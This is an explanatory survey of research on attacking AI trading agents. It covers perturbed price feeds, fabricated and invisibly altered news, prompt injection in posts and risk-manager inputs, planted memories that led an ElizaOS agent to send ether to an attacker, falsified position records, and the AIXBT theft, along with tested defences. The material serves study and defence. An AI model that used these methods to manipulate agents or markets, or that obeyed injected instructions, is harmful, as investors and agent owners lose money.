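The attacker in Nehemya and colleagues' study changes prices on their way to the agent, without placing any orders. The attacker could be a hacker who intercepts one customer's connection, a dishonest broker, or a hacker who has broken into a broker's systems. In the last two cases, every customer of that broker receives the false data.

Their three neural networks used 25 minutes of prices and volumes to predict whether a stock would be higher or lower five minutes later. They were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This margin is much larger than the few percentage points Goldblum and colleagues consider typical of profitable models, so accuracy may be lower in real trading.

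Nehemya and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each stock and model, aiming to make the model always predict a rise. They computed each one from 120 samples from three days in January 2018, then tested it on samples from the following six weeks, half of them before a rise and half before a fall. The table shows the results for 15 stocks in three price groups.

| Average share price | Average false change | Forecasts of a rise under attack | Forecasts changed by the attack | Forecasts changed by random noise |
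|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 27 cents | 91% | 41% | 16% |
| $545 | 15 cents | 90% | 40% | 16% |
| $141 | 4 cents | 94% | 44% | 18% |

The researchers present the 90% to 94% as the success rate. But the first two percentages in each row differ by 50 points, which suggests that the models were already predicting a rise in half the cases. The attack therefore reversed about 80% to 88% of the forecasts it needed to reverse. That is still a strong result, but the 90% to 94% isn't comparable with Goldblum and colleagues' 40%, which excludes forecasts that already matched the target.

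The false changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price. This is small compared with the price but not with the movements the models detect. Suppose a stock's average price falls from $100.00 in one five-minute period to $99.97 in the next. Lowering the first figure by two cents and raising the second by two cents turns the fall into a rise, from $99.98 to $99.99.

The attack was least effective in the fifth week, when the market dropped sharply several times. Changes computed on one model also worked on the others, making them predict a rise 93% to 95% of the time for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues think this is because all three models prepare their data with the same code. They add that inexperienced traders who copy the same public software could also share a weakness.

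A live feed is also harder to attack because agents usually make repeated forecasts from overlapping windows of data. The price at 10:05 is the last entry in the window that ends at 10:05 and the second-last in the window that ends at 10:06. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier attacks compute a separate change for each window, so the same price would need several contradictory false values. They required a single false value for each point in time and allowed changes of up to 10%. Under this rule, the strongest existing attack raised the mean squared error of forecasts on electricity transformer data by 6.4%, averaged over four models, and a method designed for the rule raised it by 10.9%.

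Nehemya and colleagues' perturbation also depends on its position in the victim's window. Its changes must differ from minute to minute, because raising every price equally would leave the price movements almost the same. When the window slides forward by a minute, the false values no longer line up with the pattern. The researchers tested the attack on separate samples, so their success rates don't show how well it would work against an agent that stores each price as it arrives and makes a new forecast every minute. Goldblum and colleagues' universal orders must likewise start at the right moment in the victim's window.

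A professional firm's data feed is hard to take over, but an attacker may find it easier to target a consumer's LLM agent that gets its prices from a third-party tool. However, an attacker who controls the tool could simply invent prices, as Yan and colleagues did, and would need computed changes only to avoid attracting attention.

### Newer forecasting models

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended these attacks to six larger, more recent forecasters that can handle new kinds of data without retraining. An attack with access to the gradient raised the error of one of them, TimesFM, to about 50 times its normal level on one dataset, while an attack that used only the model's outputs raised it to five times at most. Another model, TimeMoE, withstood the gradient attack well, but the output-only attack did more damage to it on all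 eight datasets, so, as with the LSTM, the failure of a gradient attack was poor evidence of robustness.

The most recent data points had the most influence on the forecasts. This helps an attacker on an exchange, who can affect only the latest prices. However, none of the eight datasets was financial, and the changes weren't always small, since the researchers allowed each data point to move by between a quarter and all of the series' variance.

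A manipulator usually wants a particular wrong forecast, and a larger error may not help. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacked a model that forecasts share prices 20 days ahead and was trained on ten years of data for 360 companies in the S&P 500. The attack's loss function depends on the slope of the forecast, so the attacker can make a stock appear to be heading up or down. With changes of up to 2% of the typical price, the average slope between the first and last forecasts doubled from about 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, while the average error rose only from $2.15 to $2.26. A standard attack that maximises error raised the average error to $3.38 but hardly affected the slope. Comparing the two attacks by forecast error alone would therefore underrate the slope attack, which is more useful to a manipulator.

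This attack is less practical than it looks from the numbers, because it requires full access to the model and control over months of daily closing prices for large companies. Anyone can check those prices against another source.

### Defences

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples, labelled with the correct outcomes, to the training data. Nehemya and colleagues tried it with their own perturbation. When manipulated examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack pushed about 70% of forecasts to a rise, down from over 90%. Accuracy on unmanipulated data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Relative to the 50% expected from guessing, the defence roughly halved both the attack's effect and the model's advantage.

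Nehemya and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is unsuitable for trading, but their test doesn't settle the question because it used a single fixed perturbation. An attacker could compute a new one against the retrained model and might do better than 70%, while a more careful training method might lose less accuracy. Luszczynski didn't attempt adversarial training because each overlapping 100-day stretch of altered prices would have needed its own file. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies adversarial training to a related task, hedging financial risk with neural networks.

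Detectors have also performed poorly. Nehemya and colleagues trained two of them on the same perturbation they were supposed to catch, an advantage no real defender would have. One missed the altered data, and the other caught more of it but raised many false alarms. Both got worse over the six weeks. Luszczynski's detector was right 52% of the time for one version of the slope attack and 56% for the other, barely better than chance. Small false movements are hard to detect because real price data are so irregular.

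A model could also use two inputs, in the hope that an attacker will corrupt only one. Ma (2026), *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, tests networks that predict the next day's gold price movement from two images of the same 15 days, a price chart and a grid of technical indicators. The scores run from 1 (always right) through 0 (no better than chance) to −1 (always wrong). A small network that processes the images separately before combining them scored 0.121. Tiny changes to the indicator image lowered this to 0.084, and changes to both images lowered it to −0.072. In a larger network with the same design, changing the indicator image alone lowered the score from 0.095 to −1. Ma describes these attacks as a stress test and doesn't claim that a market participant could carry them out. An attacker who altered the underlying prices would change both images.

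A second source of prices is still the most promising defence against a false feed. Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing several brokers' data but didn't test it. Extra feeds cost money, and delays and technical faults can make even genuine feeds disagree briefly, so a fast trader who waited for them to match would lose time. Regulators don't have this timing problem because they can compare several brokers' records after the event.

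## Fabricated and altered news

A second price feed can expose false prices, but it helps less against a false news report, because the genuine price also moves if enough traders believe the report.

### Two hoaxes that moved prices

On 25 August 2000, several news organisations republished a fake press release about Emulex, a Californian technology company. It claimed that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company, that its chief executive had resigned, and that it was revising its earnings downwards. Mark Jakob had got his former employer, the press-release distributor Internet Wire, to send it out. Within 16 minutes of its republication, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*. Nasdaq then halted trading until later that day, by which time the hoax was known. Emulex temporarily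 lost $2.2 billion in market value, and the SEC (2000) put investors' trading losses in the millions of dollars. A judge sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison (SEC, *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced*, 2001).

In the second hoax, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to post a false report at 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013 that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that AP's corporate network had earlier received phishing messages. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1%, and the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes, according to a Reuters figure given in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Oil prices and bond yields also dipped. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12 p.m.,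 and prices quickly recovered.

These hoaxes require different checks. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the false message never appeared on AP's own news wire, so a trader who compared the tweet with the wire would have found the discrepancy. Several news outlets had repeated the Emulex release, so comparing outlets would not have exposed it, and a trader would have had to ask the company or the SEC.

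### Why a plausible lie gets through

A false report doesn't conflict with the owner's instructions, because the owner wants the agent to trade on news. The model therefore can't use such a conflict as a reason to ignore the report, as it can with an injected instruction.

A true report of a chief executive's arrest and a false one can be identical word for word, so a filter that reads only the text must treat them the same way. Wang and Saxena make this argument in their October 2026 study, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, but only for filters that judge each item alone, without checking other sources or market data. The model's general knowledge is also of little help, because its training ended before the supposed event.

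Old hoaxes are an exception, since a model may have read about them in training. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, published a month earlier, Wang and Saxena replayed four real hoaxes to three models from 2026. Each model managed 300 shares in a company and chose whether to buy, sell or hold. In the AP message, they replaced Obama's name with his title.

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna sold | DeepSeek V4 Flash sold | Gemini 3.5 Flash sold |
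|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP message, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the AP message included Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. The low rate apparently reflects recall of the event rather than evaluation of the claim, so an attacker can get around it by writing a new hoax.

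Luna was more careful with the AP and Pentagon reports, noting in 307 of its 324 replies that the item needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, and 77% of the time on an invented, unsourced headline about an SEC investigation. It seems more cautious about reports of attacks on public buildings than about reports of trouble at a company, which are easier to fake and more useful to someone trading a single stock.

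### False reports and injected instructions

Wang and Saxena's October study is the most detailed test of false news on a trading agent, with about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In the main test, they wrote 25 short items, five for each of five techniques, and showed each one to their GPT-4o-mini agent ten times per stock. They did the same with 20 injected instructions. They counted any change in the agent's action or number of shares as a success. To check that these changes weren't random, they reran the clean version 150 times, and the decision never changed.

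| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A selective set of indicators | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that opinion of the stock has shifted | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| **All injected instructions** | **13.8%** |

The comparison is slightly unfair in both directions. One of the four kinds of injected instruction tried to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have. Excluding that kind raises the 13.8% to 16.2%. The items with selective indicators also told the agent to decide on those indicators alone, which is close to an instruction. Without those items, false information averages about 64%. The gap is still large either way, but it was measured on a simple agent with a fixed trading policy, and injected instructions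 have more ways to affect an agent with tools.

Success depended more on the stock than on the technique. It ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, partly because the agent had planned to buy some stocks and leave others alone.

Two news items changed the decision every time, on all 15 stocks. One reported that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. Each was about 30 words long and named no company, and adding the company's name made no difference. Because the ten repeats on each stock are not independent, Wang and Saxena treat each stock as one observation instead of counting all 300 decisions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100%. This interval may still be too narrow for other market conditions, since all the decisions come from the same trading day.

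In a smaller test on three stocks, Wang and Saxena surrounded the false report with up to 240 other headlines, and the attack still succeeded every time. Those headlines were general market news, so none contradicted the report. They leave open whether genuine coverage of the same company would weaken the attack.

### Which events work best

A further test covered 22 false events of seven types, again on all 15 stocks.

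| Type of event | Decisions changed | Range across events |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% | 29–87% |
| Company leadership, insider purchases and short-sellers | 64% | 44–78% |
| Takeovers, buybacks and dividends | 58% | 40–78% |
| Unusual options trading | 54% | 36–73% |
| Economic data | 49% | one event |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% | 22–71% |
| General opinion of the stock | 26% | 22–29% |

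Wang and Saxena conclude that the type of event predicts an attack's success better than the technique, but they acknowledge that the range within a single type can be wider than the difference between types. A rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an SEC investigation changed only 29%. Good news also changed more decisions than bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, and one of weak earnings changed 22%. This is mainly because an agent that owns no shares can buy on good news but often does nothing on bad news.

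The attacks could steer the agent as well as disrupt it. In 474 of the 543 decisions that changed, the new action matched the attacker's intended direction. In 60 of the other 69, bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase, which also suits an attacker who wants the price to fall.

The agent apparently checked that a news item was about the right company but not that it made sense for that company. A rumour that US regulators would approve the company's drug changed 80% of decisions, although none of the 15 companies, which include Exxon Mobil, Netflix and Dell, is a drug maker. When an item written for one company appeared in another company's feed, it changed only 7% of decisions on average.

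### Source names and urgency

Wang and Saxena also varied the wording of five items to see what makes them convincing. Removing either the reference to a source or the wording that marked it as urgent from the report of the chief executive's arrest lowered its success from 100% to 0%. Describing a report as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, while the length of a report made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself.

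The fall from 100% to 0% is based on little data. The researchers tested each item on a single stock, with five repeats per wording. The edits may also have changed more than the style, since the source references they removed included federal investigators and a trading halt, which is itself important news about a company.

Their September study also suggests that the result doesn't apply to every model. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case after an invented headline about an SEC investigation, even though it named no source. Wording can decide whether an attack works on a particular model, but an owner can't assume an unsourced rumour is harmless. A filter that removed signs of credibility would also weaken genuine breaking news, which contains the same signs.

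### Headlines that look unchanged

An attacker can also alter a genuine headline. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an earlier study that fooled stock-price predictors by quoting an influential user's tweet with a word or two changed. A careful reader could still spot those changes. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested two changes that readers can't see.

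One attack replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the trading software fails to match the headline to the stock and ignores it. Another adds negative words to the headline's web code, where a browser doesn't display them but a model still reads them. Both require control of the headline, which is more access than Wang and Saxena's attacker needs. A dishonest editor has that control, as does someone who intercepts the news on its way to the agent.

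Rizvani and colleagues attacked a trading system that combined a price forecast with a score for how positive or negative each headline was. The scores came from FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. In a simulation with $1 million and ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, the system returned 19.2% without an attack, while a version that ignored the news returned 7.9%. The researchers then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, reran the whole simulation, and repeated this for every stock and day that had news.

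| | Look-alike letters | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines that FinBERT misread | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Largest loss | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The 17.7-point cut is in returns over the full 14 months, although the abstract describes it as a cut in annual returns. It comes from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, which would have left the system with a return of about 1.5%. Altering the letters in Nvidia's headlines one day later would have raised the return by 4.6 points.

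A single day can matter this much because one different trade changes the cash and shares available for later trades, but the effect is suspiciously large. Ignoring all news about every stock for 14 months lowered the return by 11.3 points, while hiding one stock's headlines for one day lowered it by as much as 17.7. The average loss from a single day's attack was about a third of what the news added over the whole period. The simulated return seems to depend heavily on the exact sequence of trades, and the clean run may have been a lucky one. The study compares attacked runs only with that clean run. Comparing them with runs in which one day's trades were changed at random would show how much of the loss comes from the attack itself.

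Rizvani and colleagues also asked finance professionals how realistic it was that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. Of the 27 who replied, 24 said it was somewhat or very realistic. The sample was small, the researchers had contacted the participants themselves, and the answers are opinions about the risk, not evidence of actual attacks.

FinBERT also often misses a change in meaning when most of the words stay the same. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) tested it on financial sentences whose meaning was reversed by swapping key terms, such as "profit" for "loss", without changing the company names or figures. FinBERT missed the reversal in 90.85% of suitable sentences. An attacker gains nothing by reversing a headline if the model doesn't react, but a company could exploit the same weakness by wording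 a real loss like good news.

### Misinformation refined by feedback

Wang and Saxena did not adjust their items after writing them. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for effective false news. Its program starts with a genuine article and makes one of eight kinds of small edit, such as changing a figure, a date or the cause of an event. If a detector flags the result, the program rewrites it in an academic or journalistic style. It then discards versions that differ too much from the original or still look false, and adds the rest to the news collection that the agent searches each day.

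After each round, the program compares the agent's decision with the clean run and records which kinds of edit were present when it changed. It uses those kinds more often in later rounds. The chance of choosing edit type s is

P(s) = (1 + αhₛ) / Σ(1 + αh)

where h counts the decisions that changed when a given type was present, α sets how strongly past success counts, and the sum covers all the types. With eight types and α equal to 1, each starts with a chance of 12.5%. Once one type has three successes and the others none, its chance rises to 4/11, or 36%.

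The program also has access that an outsider would lack. To check whether an edit worked, it needs the decision the agent would have made without the edit. It can also change the agent's standing instructions, where it adds text to encourage human biases such as overconfidence.

Liu and colleagues tested it on an agent that traded bitcoin for 60 days in March and April 2023. The published percentages are based on small numbers of decisions.

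| Version of the attack | Decisions changed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Full program | 16 (26.67%) |
| Without the added bias instructions | 14 |
| Without feedback from the agent | 13 |
| Best of three existing methods | 13 |
| Without discarding poor versions | 11 |

The second row gives the best estimate of the effect false news alone can have in this test. With feedback, only three more decisions changed, which is weak evidence that feedback helps. Random variation in the model's answers could also explain some of the changed decisions.

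About 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false. Ren and colleagues describe this figure as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision, but Liu and colleagues define it as the number of false items retrieved divided by all items retrieved. Despite the false news, the agent still made its original decision on 44 of the 60 days. Subtle edits may be less persuasive than dramatic events, but the two studies used such different agents and markets that comparing their percentages can't settle this.

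The attack did little financial damage. The agent returned 22.3%, compared with 23.5% in the clean run. The three existing methods also changed the agent's decisions, but it returned between 40% and 53% under them, so changing decisions doesn't always lower returns.

### Larger and reasoning models

Wang and Saxena tested five of their strongest items on two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5, using five stocks with three runs each. The percentages are the shares of decisions that changed.

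| Model | Specific false event | Vague opinion | Fake indicators | Several sources | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o's prompt contained real indicators to compare with the fake ones, but nothing to compare with a fabricated report of an arrest. GPT-5 more than halved the success of specific false events, the most effective technique, and it ignored both of those events completely on the two stocks it had planned to leave alone. These results make it too sweeping to conclude, as Wang and Saxena do from the overall figures, that reasoning is no defence either.

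GPT-5's poor result on fake indicators comes from one item and five stocks, so a few unusual decisions could explain it. The model's answers also vary from run to run, and the check for random changes covered only GPT-4o-mini, so the attack may not have caused all of GPT-5's changed decisions.

Models from other companies were also vulnerable. When unlabeled false items were mixed into the feed, attacks succeeded 72% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 46% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures come from the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so a typical item would probably succeed less often. The TradingAgents software now runs by default on a more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, according to Wang and Saxena, but none of these tests includes it.

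Resistance to invisible changes varied widely among the ten models that Rizvani and colleagues compared. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched 88% of the altered company names to the right stock, while GPT-5 matched 50% and FinBERT less than 1%. Hidden words reversed o3's judgement of 40% of headlines and o3 Pro's judgement of 86%. o3 Pro is a more expensive version of o3, so a buyer can't infer resistance from price or reasoning ability.

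The more resistant o3 version also earned less when there was no attack, returning 16.8% compared with 19.2% for the FinBERT version, a difference of 2.4 points. Look-alike letters lowered the FinBERT version's return by an average of 3.7 points and changed the o3 version's by about 0.5. On these figures, switching to o3 raises the expected return only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months is above roughly 75%. This calculation would change if attacks were frequent.

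### Cautious settings, filters and price history

Owners can also try to protect an agent by making it more cautious. In Wang and Saxena's test on five stocks, attacks changed 70% of decisions in the aggressive setting, 55% in the medium one and 28% in the conservative one. In the conservative setting, attacks never succeeded for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, where the agent had planned to hold, but they succeeded 70% of the time for Amazon and Tesla, where it had planned to buy. Tesla's rate was lower in the aggressive setting, at 50%. Part of the apparent protection may also come from the agent trading less, since that alone makes it harder to trick into a trade.

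Text filters work well against changes that their designers know about. Rizvani and colleagues wrote one that converts look-alike Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones. It stopped their letter attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But it reverses the same list of substitutions that the attack used, and an attacker could choose others. They also tested four popular programs for collecting web text and found that only newspaper3k removes hidden words and none corrects look-alike letters by default. Such filters do not stop false statements written in ordinary text.

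Liu and colleagues tested a way to check news against price history. Their software computes recent returns, volatility and other indicators, finds similar periods in the past, and gives the agent a summary of what happened next. The agent can then question news that doesn't fit the market's recent behaviour. This lowered the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11 out of 60. The share of retrieved news that was false also fell, from 69% to 42%, so some of the improvement may come from the agent reading fewer false items rather than judging them better.

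Checking news against price history is most useful for catching false claims about trends. Price history can't show whether the police arrested someone this morning, and true but surprising news also doesn't fit the recent trend. Liu and colleagues report the attacks this check prevented, but not how often it made the agent ignore important true news.

### Checking the source

Wang and Saxena recommend checking where a report came from and whether independent outlets confirm it. The evidence comes from their September study of a simulated market, in which agents acted on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The false headline had no effect on them, but the researchers had defined it as having no second source. The test therefore measures the benefit of a check that works, not how often a real check would work.

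The real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Wang and Saxena think that all of them would probably have passed a check of the source's name alone. Counting outlets is also unreliable because several can copy one false report, as they did with Emulex. A second source is useful only if it has confirmed the facts independently.

The October study proposes acting only on claims that the company itself has confirmed, for example in an official filing. This rule would have prevented trades on the Emulex release, but no company filing can confirm or deny an explosion at the White House. The rule would also block trades on true rumours, which traders often want to act on before the company comments. Another proposal is to limit the share of an account that can be traded on one unconfirmed report. With a 10% limit, a false report could still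 trigger a trade, but a $20,000 account could put no more than $2,000 into it. A third is for the agent to trade smaller amounts when it is less certain of a source.

The researchers haven't measured how well any of these three proposals works. The only structural defence they tested in that study was passing the news through several agents, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 9% in the best arrangement and barely changed it in the worst. For future tests, they propose reporting how often a defence blocks genuine news as well as how many attacks it stops, because a filter that blocked all news would also stop every attack.

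Confirming a report also takes time. AP denied the false message five minutes after it appeared, so an agent that waited ten minutes would have avoided that hoax. But it would also have acted ten minutes late on every true report, by which time the price may already have moved.

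## Injected instructions, hijacked tools and false account records

An attacker can corrupt an agent's instructions, its tools, its memory of earlier sessions or its record of what it owns, whereas a false headline leaves the agent's own software intact.

### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the market data and the news as one sequence of text. The surrounding software can label the parts, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will follow only its owner's instructions. If someone inserts a command to sell in an ordinary post, an agent that reads the post may therefore follow it. If the agent has a tool for making payments, someone can insert a command to make a payment in the same way.

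How often this works depends on the agent. Wang and Saxena attacked an agent with a fixed trading policy and no tools, and it changed its decision in 14% of attempts. The rate was zero for four of the 15 stocks and over 50% for two others. Text that claimed authority over the agent worked most often, in 22.8% of attempts.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a larger system, modelled on TradingAgents, that traded four stocks and bitcoin over 61 days in early 2026. Adding instructions to a tenth of the social media posts it read made it sell in 29.8% of cases and buy in 24.0%, counting only decisions that didn't already match the attacker's aim. Replacing a tenth of its news articles with false ones worked in 21.8% and 19.1% of cases. Injected instructions therefore did at least as well as false news, unlike in Wang and Saxena's test, but the gap is small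 given that repeat runs of the same attack differed by about four points on average.

An attacker with inside access was far more successful. Na and colleagues placed an override at the start of the text the risk manager receives, and it worked in 95.5% of attempts to force a sale and 98.9% of attempts to force a purchase. In this system the risk manager also makes the final decision, so no later step could correct it.

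Prompt injection is much more common in research than in reported incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers AI agents of all kinds and includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, 76 of them prompt injections. It also lists 72 incidents from actual use, of which two were prompt injections and 62 involved no attacker. Trading agents may attract more attacks than these figures suggest because they control money.

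### Two agents with $5,000 each

Yan and colleagues ran the widest set of tests on an agent's internal parts. They gave an adaptive agent and a procedural one $5,000 each to trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks at recorded prices for October 2025. They tested one kind of attack per run and compared each result with a clean run. They left out fees and slippage (the difference between the expected price and the price paid). The table shows the returns for the month.

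| What the attacker changed | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, clean | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own prompts | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Stored records of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Holdings reported to the agent | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

In the first test, the researchers rewrote the prompts to reverse the buy and sell signals. They call this prompt injection, but it requires an attacker who can already edit the prompt, so the test doesn't show how well a hidden instruction would work.

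The adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost all its money in one stock. Trading costs would have lowered its return further. The procedural agent lost only 0.34 points, or $17. Its two clean runs had similar returns but different volatility (9.3% and 5.7%), so an effect that small could easily be chance.

### A false tool server

Yan and colleagues connected the adaptive agent to a fake MCP server that falsified prices and, at the same time, posts from X and Reddit, so an agent that compared the prices with the posts would have found that they agreed.

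On 22 October, the server reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. The agent treated this as a bargain and used 78% of its cash to buy five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the server showed Microsoft at $520.54 and Apple at $258.45, and the agent sold everything. On 24 October, it still counted the sold Apple shares among its holdings and made no trades.

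At the false prices, the agent had spent $1,900 and gained $3,029. On a real exchange, an order to buy Microsoft at $200 or less would not have been filled. If the second day's prices were close to the real ones, a market order for the same 14 shares would have cost about $4,900, twice the cash the agent had.

The researchers attribute the mistake on the third day to the sudden changes in the data. One sequence of events can't establish this cause, because a model may also lose track of its holdings without an attack.

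### Planted memories

If an agent remembers earlier sessions, text injected in one session can still affect it in a later one. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, free software for building agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. Bots built with it managed over $25 million at the time.

Researchers first tried a plain request, asking an ElizaOS agent in a reply on X to send 0.001 ether, worth about $2, to another account, and it did. The attack stopped working after they had the software mark all outside text as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

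A fabricated record planted in the agent's memory bypassed this defence. ElizaOS stores conversations from every user and platform in one database and adds parts of it to the model's input before the model acts. On the chat platform Discord, the researchers sent a message that combined a fabricated record of an earlier exchange with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a different user later asked it on X to transfer ether, the software retrieved the fabricated record, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address. The researchers ran this on a test network, where the currency has no value.

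The second user's request was genuine, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing. The false record also looked like the agent's own experience, which the model had no instruction to distrust.

Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of more than 150 crypto tasks and 500 attacks. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most capable of the four models they compared, resisted almost all prompt injections but followed planted memories 55.1% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours memory attacks because the test inserted each false memory directly into the model's input, whereas an attacker would first have to get it stored and retrieved. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

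Warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30% of memory attacks on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Fine-tuning the model on selected examples reduced successful attacks from 103 out of 121 to 2, without making it worse at ordinary tasks. But the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test, and each task took a single step. An adaptive attacker might find a version that the training didn't cover.

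### How a false holding leads to a wrong trade

Attackers can also falsify an agent's memory of its own account. In their second test, Yan and colleagues added invented trades to the agents' position files. These entries recorded sales of stocks the agents owned and purchases of others, with real prices and plausible times. The entries stayed in the files, so every later decision started from them. The adaptive agent's return fell by almost six points and the procedural agent's by just over one.

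Good reasoning doesn't help an agent whose account record is false. Suppose two agents each trade once a day to reach a target holding in a stock. The first should own ten shares, but its record always shows zero, so it buys ten every day. The second should own none, but its record always shows ten, so it sells ten every day.

| | Shares really held by the first agent | Shares really held by the second agent |
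|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| After day 1 | 10 | 0 |
| After day 2 | 20 | −10 |
| After day 3 | 30 | −20 |

Every day, the first agent buys ten shares and the second sells ten. Each order is correct according to the record, and a more capable model would place the same one. The negative numbers are shares the second agent has sold short, so it loses $100 if the price then rises by $5.

In their third test, Yan and colleagues tampered with the holdings in this way. The adaptive agent kept reading that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. Its largest holding grew from an average of 26% of the portfolio to 44%. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%, but only because the stock went up. The procedural agent kept reading that it held shares and kept selling them in a rising market until it had lost 61% of its money.

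That loss also depended on the lack of limits on borrowing and short selling. The procedural agent's positions averaged more than six times its capital, which a retail broker's borrowing rules would normally prevent. An account that barred short selling would have stopped the error once the agent had sold its real shares.

The researchers conclude that procedural agents withstand false information well but are highly vulnerable to false account records. The test doesn't support such a general contrast, because one agent's records understated its holdings and the other's overstated them. When both agents' files contained invented trades, the adaptive agent lost more.

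False order confirmations work similarly. They can make an agent repeat a purchase, and they can also hide a failed sale, which leaves the agent exposed to losses on an asset its records show as sold. A lost connection can cause the same errors, so a defence against tampering would be useful even without an attacker.

### The AIXBT theft

On 18 March 2025, a bot called AIXBT sent an attacker 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. AIXBT posts commentary on crypto markets and controlled a wallet used for model portfolios. Published accounts differ on whether the attacker manipulated AIXBT's model or broke into the system.

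AIXBT said in its own posts that it "got baited". The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) also suggests that the attacker may have coaxed it through social media. The bot's maintainer, who goes by rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked the model. According to rxbt's statement in Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, someone had gained access to a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* gives the same explanation but relies on a single news report.

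The maintainer's version is more likely. The bot's posts are weak evidence because a language model writes them, and one gave the loss as only 30 ether. The team also paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which is consistent with a break-in. However, the maintainer had an interest in defending the bot, and The Block noted that no detailed technical analysis existed at the time.

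On this evidence, the access controls failed first. The model then acted on instructions from its operators' own dashboard and may have had no way to tell they were false. The wallet apparently had no second check, since two queued messages were enough to move the money. Na and colleagues cite the incident as a case of adversarial inputs steering an agent, but that description omits the break-in. Requiring separate approval for the transfer could have prevented the theft, which a more resistant model might not have done.

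### Checking tools and account records

An agent's software can keep out impostors by requiring each tool server to prove its identity with a cryptographic key. The agent that Yan and colleagues attacked made no such check. Authentication confirms only who sent the data, though, so a hacker who took over the genuine server could send false prices with a valid signature. The agent would need a second source of prices to catch them.

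The equivalent defence for account records is reconciliation, in which software compares the agent's record with the broker's. Trading firms do this daily, but an agent can place many orders in a day, so it would need the comparison before each one. In the ten-share example, a check after the first order would have found a difference of ten shares and limited the damage to one trade.

The comparison must use broker records obtained by a separate route from the agent's. In the test with false holdings, the researchers altered the function the agents used to read their positions but left the true log of trades untouched. Software would have found the mismatch at once by reading the log directly, but not by using the altered function.

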